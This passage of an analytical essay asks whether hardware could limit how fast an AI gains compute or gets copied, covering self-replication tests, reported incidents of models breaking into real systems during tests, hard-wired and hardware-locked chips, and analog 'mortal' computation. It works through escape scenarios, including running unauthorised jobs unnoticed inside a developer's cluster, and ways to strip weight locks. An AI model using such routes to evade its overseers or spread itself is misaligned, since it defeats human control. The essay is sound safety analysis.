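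The leading developers have nevertheless gained compute very quickly by renting and buying chips. OpenAI went from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 390,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, a 17-fold increase in two years. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill was almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. OpenAI's compute doubled about every six months, which is fast for industrial equipment but very slow compared with reassigning chips.

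It is also faster than the world's stock of chips is growing, so it can't continue indefinitely. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute each year, while the world total triples. They would have about 40% of the total after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on, they could grow only about as fast as factories made chips, even with general-purpose hardware. They could still move their own chips from an old model to a new one, which is the fastest way for a model to gain compute.

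### Taking compute without permission

An AI might also try to gain compute that nobody has given it. Researchers call the abilities this requires autonomous replication and adaptation. According to Barnett, a system with these abilities could acquire computing resources, copy its weights to new servers, and adapt when people tried to shut it down.

The UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on the components of this ability in *RepliBench* (2025). Its 86 tasks, in 20 families, cover obtaining resources, getting model weights out of a protected system, installing a copy on other machines, and keeping it running there for a long time. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families, but in only nine on the hardest versions of the tasks. The models could start up rented machines and copy weights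 out of systems with simple protections. They struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running reliably. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly.

Counting one success in ten attempts as a pass is generous, since a real escape might fail permanently the first time somebody noticed it. Passing the stages separately is also easier than completing them all in a row. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet is far behind the models of late 2026, and the gaps in the RepliBench results may have closed. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025.

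In 2026, models entered other organisations' computers during tests that went wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration gave the models internet access. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. CNN and *The Indian Express* reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar break-ins by their own models. In July, Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates* discussed how OpenAI had accidentally hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online.

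These incidents are good evidence that current models can break into other people's computers, but weaker evidence that they can gain compute by doing so. An ordinary company's server usually has no AI chips, and the model would still have to transfer its weights there, install them, and keep the copy running after the owner noticed.

### A few stolen machines or a usable cluster

A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, enough for one set of weights the size of Kimi K2.6's with some room left for users' text. At the first example's ten copies per chip, the server might run 80 copies, though probably fewer, because a small machine can't share the work as efficiently as a large rack. A model that took control of 100 of these servers would have 800 chips and could perhaps run 8,000 copies. At the end of 2025, Anthropic was using about 1,500 times as much compute as those 800 chips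 provide.

Ordinary computers would help much less. Gaming graphics cards often have 24 gigabytes of memory, so the model would have to spread its 500 gigabytes over at least 21 of them. If the cards were in different homes and sending data from one to the next over the internet took 20 milliseconds, each token would take about 0.4 seconds. Each copy would then write two or three tokens per second instead of 50.

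A model with stolen money could rent chips instead, but large amounts of compute are expensive. Anthropic's deal for the Colossus data centres costs no more than $50,000 a year per H100-equivalent. At that price, a million dollars would rent 20 for a year. Cheaper chips are surely available, but even at a tenth of the price, 100,000 would cost $500 million a year.

A cluster of that size is also hard to hide. OpenAI's data centres had a power capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or a little over one kilowatt for each H100-equivalent. At that ratio, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 110 megawatts, as much as 90,000 American homes. The owner of the site would notice if someone else was using it.

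A model might do better by staying in its developer's data centres. If it could start unauthorised jobs there, it would have fast links and suitable software, and it might not need to move its weights. With 0.1% of a million chips, it could run about 10,000 copies, by the same arithmetic as before. Whether anyone noticed would depend on how carefully the developer tracked the use of its chips. Taking over a large part of the cluster would be much harder to hide, because researchers and customers would lose capacity they were expecting.

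A few stolen machines could still be dangerous. Barnett warns that it might be extraordinarily difficult to shut down a capable model that had spread to many places and could keep itself running. It could also do harm from a single server, for example by attacking other computers. But 8,000 copies could do far less work than the millions its developer could run, and 800 scattered chips are far short of Barnett's figure of 10,000 or more for training a leading model.

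This comparison will change as AI becomes more efficient. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, so a machine that is nearly useless to an escaped model today could become useful in a few years. But Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that while better efficiency lets more people reach a given level of performance, it also raises what the largest users of compute can achieve, so those users tend to keep their lead. An AI with a few hundred stolen chips would probably remain far behind one whose developer gave it a hundred thousand.

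## How firmly can a digital model be fixed to a chip?

A developer can give GPUs to a new model within days because the chips can run many models and the model can run on many chips. Dedicated hardware removes one or both of these kinds of flexibility. Engineers have already built chips that run only one model and work well. Confining a digital model to one chip is much harder, because the model is a set of numbers and somebody usually keeps another copy.

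### Chips built for one architecture

Sohu, the transformer chip that Etched announced in 2024, trades programmability for more arithmetic. A GPU uses most of its area for circuits that let it run many kinds of program. Etched illustrated this by counting transistors on NVIDIA's H100, which has about 270,000 circuits for multiplying matrices, the main work of a neural network. Each circuit multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which takes about 10,000 transistors. Together, these circuits use 2.7 billion of the chip's 80 billion transistors, or about 3%. A chip that runs only transformers can omit much of the rest and use the space for more arithmetic circuits.

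Etched said that a server with eight Sohu chips would replace 160 H100s when running Llama 70B, a mid-sized model from Meta. Each Sohu would therefore do the work of 20 H100s. Etched expected Sohu to reach over 90% of its peak speed in practice, compared with about 30% for a GPU. That accounts for a threefold gain, so the extra circuits would have to provide the remaining factor of nearly seven. These figures were projections, since Etched's first prototype came off the production line only in 2026.

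xpu.pub's *Etched Sohu Commits Transformers to Silicon* judged a 20-fold gain feasible, but noted that the transistor count probably leaves out spare circuitry that manufacturers add to increase yields. Some engineers who read the announcement were more doubtful because of memory. A chip can't multiply by weights faster than memory delivers them, and Sohu's memory was reportedly only about 1.8 times as fast as an H100's.

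Etched replied that arithmetic limits a chip's speed when it serves many users at once. In its example, the chip processes 2,048 tokens of input from one user and, in the same step, produces one new token for each of 127 others. With 70 billion weights and two operations per weight, these 2,175 tokens take about 304 trillion operations. The chip must also load 140 gigabytes of weights and 72 gigabytes of stored intermediate results. An H200, the H100's successor, would need about seven times its peak speed to finish the arithmetic in the time its memory takes to deliver the data.

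The reply works for that example, but many newer models do less arithmetic for each stored weight. Kimi K2.6 uses only 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token, so it does about a thirtieth as much arithmetic per stored weight as a model that uses them all. When it serves many users, the chip still has to load most of the weights, because different tokens need different ones. Extra arithmetic circuits therefore help less with such a model, and a 20-fold gain looks much less likely.

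A fixed design can also become obsolete. Etched wrote in 2024 that its chips would be "useless" if another architecture replaced the transformer. Even a small change might be enough. The xpu.pub analyst recalls a networking chip with a circuit that extracted five values from each data packet at high speed, as a customer had asked. After the chip was finished, the customer wanted seven, and the circuit became useless.

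Some readers of Etched's announcement estimated that the company would need about three years to release a chip for a new architecture. Etched's own history fits that estimate. *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes its chief executive, Gavin Uberti, as saying that the first rack took three years "from scratch" and that the next would be much faster. The trading firm Jane Street, an investor and Etched's first customer, installed a rack in July 2026. In June, Etched said it had $1 billion in signed sales contracts (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia rival Etched raises $800M with backing from Jane Street*).

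It is less clear how specialised the finished chip is. According to Deutscher, Etched began with chips optimised for specific models and later switched to chips that support a variety of architectures. But in June 2026, Schilling's *Etched und der spezialisierte KI-Chip* still described the product as the transformer architecture cast in silicon. Both could be right if the supported architectures are all kinds of transformer. If Etched has moved beyond transformers, the best-known attempt to fix an architecture in a chip became more general before it reached customers.

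Even the original Sohu would have done little to stop reallocation. Etched said it would run the current models of Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the owner of 100,000 Sohu chips could switch them all from an old transformer to a new one by loading new weights, just as with GPUs. The chips would hold back only a model with a different architecture, for which suitable hardware might be years away. They could therefore slow a capability jump that came from a new architecture, but not one that came from a better-trained transformer.

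### Weights built into the circuits

In February 2026, Taalas unveiled HC1, which goes much further because its circuits contain the weights of Llama 3.1 8B. The main purpose is to avoid moving the weights. HC1 produces about 17,000 tokens per second from 8 billion weights of roughly half a byte each. An ordinary chip serving one user at that speed would have to read about 68 terabytes per second from memory, which is the combined memory bandwidth of eight or nine of the GPUs in the rack that runs Kimi K2.6.

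The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) explains that HC1 keeps the weights in mask ROM, a read-only memory whose contents the factory sets through the pattern of the chip's layers. Ljubisa Bajic, Taalas's chief executive, told the publication that a single transistor stores a four-bit weight and does the multiplication for it. Taalas has not published the method, but its patent filings suggest how it might work.

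A four-bit weight can have only 16 values. The chip could multiply an incoming number by all 16 of them once and put the results on 16 wires. A metal connection at the position of each weight would then lead to the wire with the right result, so a weight of 5 would be connected to the wire carrying five times the input. Thousands of weights could share the same 16 multiplications, and the model would consist of a pattern of connections. This would explain why Taalas has to change only two layers of metal to put a different model on the chip.

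Beside the read-only memory, HC1 has SRAM, a fast memory that the chip can rewrite. It holds the intermediate results for the user's text, which is why the amount of text can vary. It also holds the low-rank adapters. Suppose that one layer of the model multiplies its input x by a grid of weights W, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. An adapter adds two much thinner grids, A with 16 rows and B with 16 columns, and the layer's output changes from

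Wx to Wx + B(Ax).

W contains about 16.8 million weights, while A and B together contain about 131,000, less than 1% as many. Such an adapter can change the model's tone or how readily it refuses requests. It can also add some knowledge, but nearly everything the model learned in its original training stays in W.

The reported two months from weights to chip should also be treated with some caution. The Next Platform describes it as the time until a customer has working cards, but the figure comes from Taalas. *Hardwired*, a newsletter article from early 2026, notes that the company has not yet shown it can keep to this schedule at production volume. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, suspected a long lead time because the Llama model was from July 2024. That 19-month gap is not a fair test of the schedule, though, because Taalas was also designing the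 chip during that time.

If most layers are the same for every model, a factory could presumably shorten the delay further by stocking partly finished wafers and adding the remaining layers when new weights arrived. The time saved would depend on how late in production the two model-specific layers come. Anyone who wants hard-wiring to slow AI down would have to count the partly finished wafers as well as the finished chips, because those wafers would not yet be committed to any model.

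### How many chips a large model needs

HC1 is about as large as a single chip can be. It measures 815 square millimetres, close to the limit of what the factory's equipment can print in one piece, and holds 8 billion weights. One copy of a model with a trillion weights would therefore need

10^12 / (8 × 10^9) = 125 dies,

where a die is one piece of silicon. Together they would cover about a tenth of a square metre. At 200 watts each, the figure Bajic gives for an HC1 card, they would use about 25 kilowatts. By comparison, three of the GPUs in the Kimi K2.6 rack have enough memory for that model's trillion weights.

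Taalas plans to fit more parameters on each die. Its next chip, HC2, is for models of about 20 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). If each die held that many, a trillion-parameter model would need 50 dies. HC2 also uses a standard four-bit number format, which Bajic expects to fix the quality loss from HC1's mixture of three-bit and six-bit weights. In February he planned to have a leading model running on HC2 by winter.

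A model spread over many dies would have a few of its layers on each die and would have to pass intermediate results from one die to the next. The Next Platform considers ordinary connections between cards fast enough for this, but *Hardwired* calls splitting a model across dies a categorically harder engineering problem than putting a small model on one die.

Taalas gave a figure for a larger model, DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion weights. Wccftech's *This new AI chipmaker Taalas hard wires AI models into silicon* reports that 30 chips produced 12,000 tokens per second for one user. At HC1's density the model would need 84 dies, so the figure must be for something like HC2. Taalas was still planning HC2 at the time, so the figure was probably a projection, not a hardware test.

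If the projection is right, each hard-wired chip would support about as many copies as a GPU does. A set producing 12,000 tokens per second could serve 240 users in turn at 50 tokens per second each, provided it had enough memory for their text. That is eight per chip, compared with ten in the earlier example of a GPU cluster. A million copies would take about 125,000 hard-wired chips, and a factory would have to make every one of them for that particular model.

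### Weights that need a secret

A hardware-locked model can use ordinary chips, because the lock is in the model's file. Clifford and colleagues divide locks into two kinds. Without the right hardware, a hard lock makes the model useless, and a soft lock makes it slower or less accurate.

Hard locks depend on a hardware fingerprint. A standard mathematical function turns the fingerprint into an encryption key for the weights, and the authorised chip recomputes that key each time it loads the model. Clifford and colleagues considered three fingerprints.

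| Fingerprint | Chips that share it | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles needed for repeated additions | Often several products of one generation | At most 2^20, about a million |
| Small rounding errors in a series of calculations | GPUs of the same model with the same software version | Uncertain, and probably far below the theoretical maximum |
| Pattern in which memory cells start up | One chip, or a wider group if the owner prefers | More than 2^256, about 10^77 |

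In a test of the encryption, a small model that sorts pictures into ten classes kept its accuracy of 95.4% with the right fingerprint but got only 10%, the same as guessing, with any other.

An attacker without the hardware can try possible fingerprints one by one. In these tests, each attempt took a processor between 0.3 and 2.7 seconds, depending on the scrambling method. A million attempts would take one processor between 4 and 33 days, and a thousand processors less than an hour. The clock fingerprint is therefore far too easy to guess to protect a valuable model, whereas nobody could try all 10^77 start-up patterns. Anybody who owns a matching card can also measure the clock fingerprint directly.

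Clifford and colleagues also made each guess slower to check. A neural network's weights tend to cluster around zero, but decrypting them with a wrong key gives numbers spread evenly over the whole range. An attacker can therefore reject a wrong key without running the model. To prevent this, the owner can first convert the weights into evenly spread numbers and encrypt those. The file includes instructions for converting them back, so even a wrong key produces weights that look normal. The attacker then has to run the model on test data after every guess, which takes much longer for a large model.

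An earlier method, the Hardware Protected Neural Network, locks a model to hardware during training. The training procedure depends on a secret key stored in a trusted device, and the finished weights work properly only on hardware with that key.

Soft locks turned out to be weaker. One kind targets pruning, in which a developer sets some weights to zero so that the model takes less memory and runs faster on suitable chips. Clifford and colleagues trained models to do well in their normal form and badly after pruning. They minimised

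L(normal) + λ(ε − L(pruned))²,

where L measures the model's errors, ε is a high target for the errors of the pruned model, and λ sets how much that target matters. On one image task, the locked model scored 93% in its normal form and about 10% after pruning. A second kind of lock, against storing the weights in a less precise number format, worked in several cases. It failed between two different eight-bit formats, where the model lost 41 percentage points of accuracy even on the authorised hardware.

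Attackers could remove some of these locks. For a lock against pruning half the weights, further training restored most of the accuracy in about five passes through the data. Locks against lighter pruning held up better. In some cases, adding random noise to the weights was enough to recover much of the performance. An attacker could also leave the lock in place and imitate the authorised format in software, which roughly halved the speed of a language model with 2.7 billion weights. That slowdown might discourage a company that wants to sell a copied model cheaply, but it would hardly hold back an AI that could gain a hundred times as much compute.

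Hard locks have a different weakness. The tests assume an attacker who has the encrypted file but can't physically access the authorised hardware or mount sophisticated side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from things like a chip's timing or power use. But the chip decrypts the weights when it loads them, leaving them in its memory in usable form. An intruder who controls the machine, or a model that had taken control of its own server, might copy them from there. To guard against this, Clifford and colleagues suggest combining locks with trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that other software on the machine can't read. The H100 and H200 have them.

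A lock can also shut out the rightful owner. Clifford and colleagues mention driver updates, minor chip revisions and ageing hardware as possible problems, and estimate error rates of about 5% for the rounding and memory fingerprints. A cautious owner would keep an unlocked backup in case the lock failed, but a thief could steal the backup.

Locking a model to more chips would take its developer very little time. The test model had more than ten million weights, and locking it took between 0.3 and 2.7 seconds of processor time. If the time grows in proportion to the number of weights, as Clifford and colleagues expect, a trillion weights would take between 8 and 75 hours on one processor, or less than an hour on a hundred. A developer could lock its model to a new group of GPUs the same day it decided to use them. Hardware locks would therefore limit how fast a model gains compute only if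 someone other than the developer controlled the keys.

### The copies that remain

Jeremy Kalfus argued that the risk of a model leaking its own weights is "near-zero" with hard-wired chips, because the weights no longer exist anywhere in digital form once the model runs on such a chip. Another LessWrong user replied that this blocks one kind of attack, and that calling the remaining risk near zero showed the wrong mindset for security. Kalfus agreed that the claim was strong but couldn't think of another way for the weights to get out.

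Kalfus is right about the chip itself. A model running on HC1 produces text, and the software around it has no weight file to send anywhere. Breaking into the server would therefore not give an attacker the weights, as it could with a GPU, which holds usable weights in memory. This is an improvement that doesn't depend on keeping a key secret.

The difficulty is the weight file that the chip designer worked from. The masks, which are the templates the factory uses to print the chip's layers, contain the same numbers in another form. The developer also has reasons to keep the file, because training a new adapter normally involves running the original model on general-purpose chips, and the next version of the model may start from the old weights. A model good at hacking could look for the file on the developer's systems, even if its own chip contained nothing it could steal.

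The weights of Llama 3.1 8B are public, so nobody needs to steal them. *Hardwired* points out that a compressed version runs, though slowly, on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer.

A developer could delete every copy of the weights file once the factory had finished, but it would have to trust that no employee, contractor or intruder had kept one, and outsiders would find this almost impossible to check. Even then, someone with a laboratory might recover the weights by taking a chip apart and photographing its layers, because the factory wrote them into the chip as a physical pattern. That would be slow and expensive, and a model could not easily do it alone, but a government might think it worthwhile.

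Distillation also remains possible, and a chip as fast as HC1 could generate about 1.5 billion tokens a day for training an imitation. Clifford and colleagues acknowledge that their locks don't prevent this either, though they expect it to be expensive for an attacker. The developer can limit what strangers ask a model in its data centre, but loses that control when the chip is inside a consumer's device.

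### Repairing a model that is part of a chip

The quickest repair for a dangerous hard-wired model is a new adapter, which could make the model refuse certain requests. The dangerous knowledge would remain in the original weights. The adapter would sit in rewritable memory, so an attacker could also undo the repair. According to *AI baked into silicon*, this would probably be harder than altering a model whose weights are freely available, but somebody with resources could do it, and a working method would spread.

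A more thorough repair needs new chips, which would take at least two months by Taalas's figure, plus the time to manufacture and install them. The cost may be less of a problem. Paresh Kharya, Taalas's vice-president of products, told The Next Platform that training a model costs about 100 times as much as getting customised chips for it in reasonable volumes. Until the new chips are installed, the developer would have to either keep running the bad model or do without the old chips, since they can't run anything else.

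The developer has no access to chips in consumer products and no record of how people use them. *AI baked into silicon* describes a scenario in which someone buys a few thousand cheap devices, removes their safeguards and uses them for disinformation. It also notes that the cheapest chips will hold the weakest models, which are unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon, and that a person who wants to misuse such a chip must physically obtain one. By contrast, if a downloadable model leaks once, people can make millions of copies.

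Hard-wiring also offers some protection against tampering. Neither an intruder nor the model itself can secretly retrain a hard-wired model's main weights. If testers examine one chip thoroughly, they can expect others of the same design to behave the same way, apart from differences caused by manufacturing faults or adapters. But any dangerous tendency the testers miss will be in every chip of that design.

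The measures that would tie a model most firmly to its chips would also make it hardest to repair. A developer could leave out the adapter memory, so that nobody could change the model's behaviour, and delete the weight file, so that nobody could run the model elsewhere. The developer then couldn't correct a fault, or study the weights on other hardware to find the cause. It could only switch the chips off and replace them with chips for a different model.

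## Could analog hardware make a model impossible to copy?

Binding a digital model to a chip fails if someone still has a file of its weights, but an AI that learned on an analog device might never exist as a file.

Hinton introduced the term "mortal computation" in a 2022 paper about a new training method, the Forward-Forward algorithm. According to Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, the paper describes a learning task that exploits unknown properties of the hardware, such as variations in how its parts connect and respond to signals. Kleiner explains that ordinary software is immortal because every program is a combination of basic operations that are fixed for each family of processors, so any chip that can perform those operations can run the program. A device that has learned from its own quirks has no such set of operations in common with other devices.

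Hinton's original aim was to save energy. In Sana's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a podcast interview, he recalls spending his last couple of years at Google looking for a way to run large language models on analog hardware with about 30 watts, like a brain, instead of something like a megawatt, but says he "never made it work". His suggestion to *Wired* that analog hardware might be safer came out of this research. Analog hardware saves energy when it uses a device's natural behavior. As Lavdevant and colleagues explain, making a physical device imitate ideal arithmetic often takes complicated circuits and tightly controlled operating conditions, which reduce efficiency. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) describes mortality as the trade-off for that saving, because the natural variation between devices then affects the result.

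*Mortal Computation* (2023) goes further and suggests that AGI may require this kind of hardware. If that were true, nobody would need to bind an AGI to its hardware on purpose. But the progress of digital models since 2023 makes such a requirement look unlikely.

### Why the same settings give different answers

In an analog array, each weight is the conductance of a small component, meaning how easily current flows through it. Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability*, used memristors, components whose conductance changes when they receive a voltage pulse and then stays near the new value. The current through a memristor equals the voltage multiplied by the conductance, so the component multiplies its input by its weight. Currents that flow into the same wire add up, so the wire does the addition. Conductance can't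 be negative, so each weight takes two memristors, and the output current is

I = V × sum of (G⁺ − G⁻) × x,

where x is an input, V is the voltage used for reading, and G⁺ and G⁻ are the conductances of the two memristors for that input. The array does all these multiplications at once and never has to fetch a weight from memory.

Individual memristors differ from one another. Renaudineau and colleagues sent repeated small pulses through 1,268 of them, each meant to lower the conductance slightly. In most, the conductance fell in nearly a straight line, but a minority hardly followed this pattern, and in some it tended to rise.

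A small example shows how such differences tie a network to its device. Suppose an artificial neuron has two inputs, both at 0.1 volts. Current from the first component counts towards "yes" and current from the second counts against it. The components are set to conductances of 50 and 55 microsiemens. On device A, the first component conducts 10% more than its setting and the second 10% less. On device B, the first conducts 10% less and the second 10% more.

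| Hardware | First current (microamps) | Second current (microamps) | Difference | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal components | 5.00 | 5.50 | −0.50 | No |
| Device A | 5.50 | 4.95 | +0.55 | Yes |
| Device B | 4.50 | 6.05 | −1.55 | No |

If the network learned on device A and "yes" was the right answer, there was no reason for training to change these settings. But they are wrong for device B, and also for a digital computer that does the arithmetic perfectly. A large network has many such errors, and each layer passes its errors on to the next. Some cancel out, so a copy with the same settings might work badly instead of failing completely. How badly it worked would depend on how much the devices differ.

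The list of settings is not enough to copy the network, but someone who also accurately measured the true conductances on both devices could copy it. In the example, they would set device B to 61.1 and 45 microsiemens. Its components would then conduct 55 and 49.5, exactly as on device A, and the answer would be "yes" again.

### Training without a backward pass

Developers train nearly all current models with backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error. Consider a network with two layers of weights, W₁ and W₂. The first layer turns the input x into activities f(W₁x), where f describes how a neuron responds to its total input. The second layer multiplies those activities by W₂ to produce the output. If the output has an error e, backpropagation calculates the first layer's share of the blame as

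(W₂ᵀe) × f′(W₁x),

where W₂ᵀ means using the second layer's weights in the reverse direction and f′ is the slope of each neuron's response. A digital computer has all these quantities exactly. On an analog device, the true W₂ differs from its settings and each neuron has its own slightly different f, so the calculation assigns blame wrongly unless somebody has measured them all. In a deep network the mistakes build up as the error passes back through the layers. Renaudineau and colleagues add two practical problems: the array needs extra circuits to send signals backwards, and it has to store every layer's activities until the backward pass.

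Engineers can get around the difficulty with the help of an outside digital computer. *Safety of self-assembled neuromorphic hardware* (Rager and Webster, 2023) describes physics-aware training, in which the computer optimises a physical device's settings by backpropagation, using a digital model of the device. Researchers have used this method to make crystals and microphones classify images and sounds. However, it leaves behind a digital model of the device and a file of its settings, which would help anyone trying to copy the AI.

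Hinton wanted a procedure that could use the analog properties "without having a good model of those properties". The Forward-Forward algorithm avoids the backward pass by giving each layer its own goal. The network runs forwards once on good data, such as a picture with the right label, and once on bad data, such as the same picture with a wrong label. Each layer has a score called goodness, which in the original version comes from the squares of its neurons' activities. If three neurons have activities of 1, 2 and 2, the sum of squares is 9. Training adjusts the layer's weights so that goodness is above a threshold for good data and below it for bad data. Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, write the quantity that each layer minimises as

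−log σ(G⁺ − θ) − log σ(θ − G⁻),

where G⁺ and G⁻ are here the goodness for good and bad data, θ is the threshold, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 5, a goodness of 9 adds only 0.02 to the total if the data were good, but 4.02 if they were bad.

This formula uses only a layer's own inputs and activities, with nothing from later layers. Activities measured on the device already include the effects of its quirks. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) compares the method to training a series of shallow networks, each taking the previous network's activities as input.

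### How well forward-only learning works

The method has improved greatly since 2022 but still falls behind backpropagation on harder tasks. *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling* (Chen, 2026) puts the original algorithm's accuracy at roughly 59% on CIFAR-10, a test with small pictures in ten classes. That was about 35 percentage points below backpropagation, though part of the gap came from a weaker network design. By May 2026, Chen had a version that reached 91.8%. With the same network design and training recipe, backpropagation was ahead by 2.4 points on CIFAR-10 and by 5.9 points on a similar test with 100 classes.

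The gap looked much larger on bigger pictures. Chen's version scored 49.4% on a 100-class part of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, compared with 75.6% for a network trained with backpropagation. The two networks had different designs, so the comparison is rough. *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding* (Gong, Staszewski and Xu, 2025) had already reported 51.58% on the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, so Forward-Forward learning can probably do better than Chen's result on pictures of this size.

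Training can also take much longer. In *Beyond Backpropagation* (2025), a network trained with Forward-Forward recognised items of clothing slightly more accurately than one trained with backpropagation (89.6% against 88.9%), but it needed about 90 passes through the training data instead of 16.

Wu and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. First, all the layers learn at the same time, so each layer learns from inputs that keep changing. Second, deeper layers represent different inputs in increasingly similar ways, which makes the inputs harder to tell apart. The mathematical case for the first explanation is incomplete, because it sets only an upper limit on the resulting error and covers only networks whose weights stay close to their starting values. In their experiments, though, training improved quickly and then stalled, as the theory suggests. Both problems get worse with depth,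 which counts against training a large language model this way.

On a small network, the disadvantage can disappear. Renaudineau and colleagues trained memristor networks to tell apart four species of bear. An ordinary software network reduced each photograph to 32 numbers, which two layers of memristor weights learned to classify. Two forward-only methods reached 89.5% and 89.6% accuracy, and backpropagation on the same memristors reached 90.0%, a difference small enough to be chance. The trained networks kept their accuracy for at least a month. The arrays contained many imperfect components, so these results are good evidence that learning can work around them. But the largest array had 8,064 memristors, enough for 4,032 weights, and the largest current AI models have about 250 million times as many weights.

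### Teaching another device

Even if nobody could copy the weights of a mortal AI, its knowledge could still pass to another device through distillation. Hinton compares this to conversation, in which one person produces sentences and the listener works out how to change their brain so that they would have said the same thing. In the Sana interview he calls it "a very inefficient way of communicating knowledge".

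Speech is an inefficient way to share knowledge, by Hinton's figures. According to notes on one of his talks, he estimates that a spoken sentence carries about 100 bits. Copies of a large digital model exchange about a trillion bits each time they average their weight changes, as much as ten billion sentences carry. Someone who spoke one sentence every five seconds without a break would need about 1,600 years to say them all. A link that carries 100 gigabits per second would send the same trillion bits in ten seconds.

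An analog AI could teach another model faster than people speak. If it wrote as fast as the Taalas chip, 17,000 tokens per second, and a sentence took about 20 tokens, ten billion sentences would take 136 days. A language model also calculates a probability for every possible next token before it writes one, and the teacher could send these probabilities to the student. If it sent those of the 100 most likely tokens, at about ten bits each, every token written would provide around 1,000 bits, and the whole trillion bits would take about 16 hours.

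These comparisons are rough, because a bit of text is not equivalent to a bit of weight data. A student may need far fewer than a trillion bits to imitate its teacher usefully, and it also needs time to learn from what it receives. But the calculation suggests that the speed at which people teach each other is a poor guide to how fast knowledge would pass between analog machines. One recorded set of answers could also teach a thousand devices at once.

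Mortal devices would lose more in merging. Digital copies can average their weight changes because a given change has the same effect on each copy. In the earlier example, though, raising the first setting by 10 microsiemens adds 11 on device A and only 9 on device B. The best settings for the two devices may also be quite different, so an average might suit neither. A thousand mortal AIs that had each studied a different subject would therefore have to teach one another.

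### Reading the weights out

The memristor experiments show that present-day analog hardware is far from uncopyable. To save time with the two-layer networks, Renaudineau and colleagues measured the conductance of the memristors and did the multiplications in software. The trained network therefore existed as ordinary numbers and ran on a digital computer. They could measure the conductance because their arrays have circuits for reading the memristors.

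Engineers can write weights into such arrays as well. The usual method, program-and-verify, alternates pulses and measurements until a component reaches its target. Other groups have trained networks on ordinary computers, written the weights into memristors this way, and found that the weights lasted for weeks. Program-and-verify uses 460 times as much energy as the small pulses in the bear experiment. That is a serious drawback during training, when the weights change constantly, but making a copy requires setting each component only once.

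A designer could leave out the reading circuits to pack the components more densely. People in online debates disagree about how much this would hinder copying. Some expect copying to remain a modest engineering task, perhaps a few years' work for a few hundred engineers and graduate students, and small compared with creating AGI. Others largely agree that copying would be possible, and much easier than copying a human brain, but expect it to get harder as designs become more brain-like.

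People who think analog models could be copied propose several methods. A designer could add connections that read the activity between some of the layers. These would take up little space and give a student model, trained to imitate the analog one, much more to learn from than the final output. An owner could also distil the analog model into a digital one once, however expensive that is, and then copy the digital version.

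A third method is to work out the weights from the device's behaviour. On device A, an engineer could apply 0.1 volts to the first input and nothing to the second. The current would be 5.5 microamps, and dividing it by the voltage gives the true conductance of 55 microsiemens without opening the device. Each test measures every output at once, so 4,096 tests would reveal the nearly 17 million weights in a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs. A model with a trillion weights contains about 60,000 grids of that size and would need about 240 million tests. At a million tests per second, these would take about four minutes, or seven hours if each test had to be repeated 100 times because of noise.

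This estimate favours the copier because it assumes that the engineer can send signals into every layer separately and that each component responds in proportion to its input. Components with more complicated responses would need more tests, and the densest designs might lack the connections needed to reach each layer separately. These difficulties are the main reason to think copying would be harder in brain-like hardware.

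Kleiner distinguishes two readings of mortal computation. On one, it is an ordinary computation whose details an outside programmer doesn't fully know. On the other, it does something that no ordinary computer program does. The memristor networks fit the first reading, and whether a model on that kind of hardware can be copied depends on how much measurement someone is willing to pay for.

Companies would also want to be able to copy models from their analog hardware, so that many copies could learn together. The gears to ascension points out that the efficiency Hinton hoped for comes from calculating where the weights are stored, which doesn't require the model to be uncopyable. A company could get most of the energy saving and still keep the circuits that read out the weights. Models on analog hardware would then be uncopyable only if somebody chose to make them so.

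The main benefit of analog hardware would be protection against theft over a network. A hard-wired chip also gives this protection, but it leaves behind a file of the weights, which analog hardware would not. To copy the model directly, a thief would need control of the device's test connections, or physical access and a laboratory, but they could still distill the model without either.

### More intelligence per watt, and less to inspect

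The efficiency that makes analog hardware attractive could also make AI harder to control. Rager and Webster examined networks of tiny wires that arrange themselves at random, a kind of neuromorphic hardware, which is modelled on the brain. They estimated that such a network uses about 10^−14 joules per operation, compared with 10^−12 for the A100, an older NVIDIA GPU. The estimate is very rough because the figure for the wires comes from single pulses, and the conversion between the two kinds of operation is based on a test with handwritten digits.

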